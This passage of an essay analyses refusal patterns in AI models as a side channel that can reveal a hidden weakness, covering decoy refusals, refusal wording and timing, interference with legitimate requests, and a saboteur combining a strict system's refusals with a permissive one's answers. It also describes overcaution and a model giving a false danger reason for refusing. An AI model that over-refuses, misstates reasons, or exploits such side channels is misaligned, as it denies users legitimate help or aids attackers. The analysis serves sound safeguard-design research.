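| 5 | 20% | 500 days | 4 |
| 20 | 5% | 2,000 days | 19 |
| 40 | 2.5% | 4,000 days | 39 |

Each extra refusal adds about 100 days to the search. Going from one refusal to five leaves engineers without answers on only four harmless coatings and lengthens the search from about three months to well over a year, which might be enough time to recoat the most important tanks. Refusing all 40 would protect the secret for about 11 years, but engineers would lose every useful answer. The formal guardrail treats abstention as the safe baseline, and only the last row comes close to justifying that.

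The system has to refuse the same decoy questions every time. Suppose it always refuses questions about the weak coating and refuses 30% of other questions at random. It would refuse five questions in a row about a given harmless coating only about 0.24% of the time. After five rounds of questions about all 40 coatings, there is about a 91% chance that the weak one would be the only coating the system had never discussed. Refusing all questions at random at the same rate would avoid this, but the system would then sometimes answer a question about the weak coating and reveal the secret.

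The wording of a refusal also matters. If the system gives the danger of the coating as its reason for not discussing a decoy, it makes a false statement about a harmless product. A neutral message that the system does not cover the coating would avoid this but would be less helpful.

Even a broad refusal can reveal a discovery if it starts just after the discovery is made. Flyorov noticed the silence about fission because the journals had once been full of it. If the system answered questions about every coating until March and about none from April, users would learn that something happened in March. To avoid this, the operator would have to restrict the whole class before the discovery, when there is no particular reason to do so, or phase the restriction in with an unrelated update.

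Real systems already interfere with legitimate requests, even without decoys. *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift* (Mahato, 2026) tested six configurations of safeguards for biology assistants against a rule that they interfere with at most 20% of legitimate requests. Two passed at first, both because of the same provider's own refusals rather than the added safeguards. On 104 new pairs of requests, the safeguards still distinguished risky requests from benign ones, but they interfered with more than 20% of the legitimate requests. Adding decoys would increase that share.

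Giving verified engineers full answers, as a human reviewer might, would reduce this drawback. The system could also avoid refusals entirely by answering every question about cleaning a coating with the same short list of approved products, whichever coating the user names. A maintenance crew would get what it needs, and there would be no gap in the answers to notice. A researcher who wants to know how coatings fail would learn nothing, so this works better for a help line than for a research assistant.

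Any of these remedies can fail if another system answers the question. CTC Sentinel cites a July 2026 study in which the nonprofit Tech Against Terrorism questioned 27 AI models about weapons of mass destruction. Fifteen supplied information beyond what was publicly available. In Zhang's study, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting information relevant to dual-use work despite safeguards. A saboteur could learn from a strict system's refusals where to look, then ask a more permissive system for the details. If only one laboratory has made a new discovery, other systems may have nothing to add, and the pattern of refusals matters more.

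No published study appears to have tested whether attackers learn from refusals. The experiment would be easy to run with invented materials. Researchers would hide one weakness in a question-answering system and randomly assign volunteers to a version that refuses only the sensitive questions, one that also refuses a fixed set of decoy questions, or one that refuses the whole class of questions. They would offer a prize for finding the weakness without mentioning that refusals might be a clue. If most people with the narrow version found it no faster than the rest, operators could keep refusals narrow and avoid turning away legitimate users unnecessarily. The researchers should also recruit some specialists in the field, because the reader who noticed the missing fission papers was a specialist.
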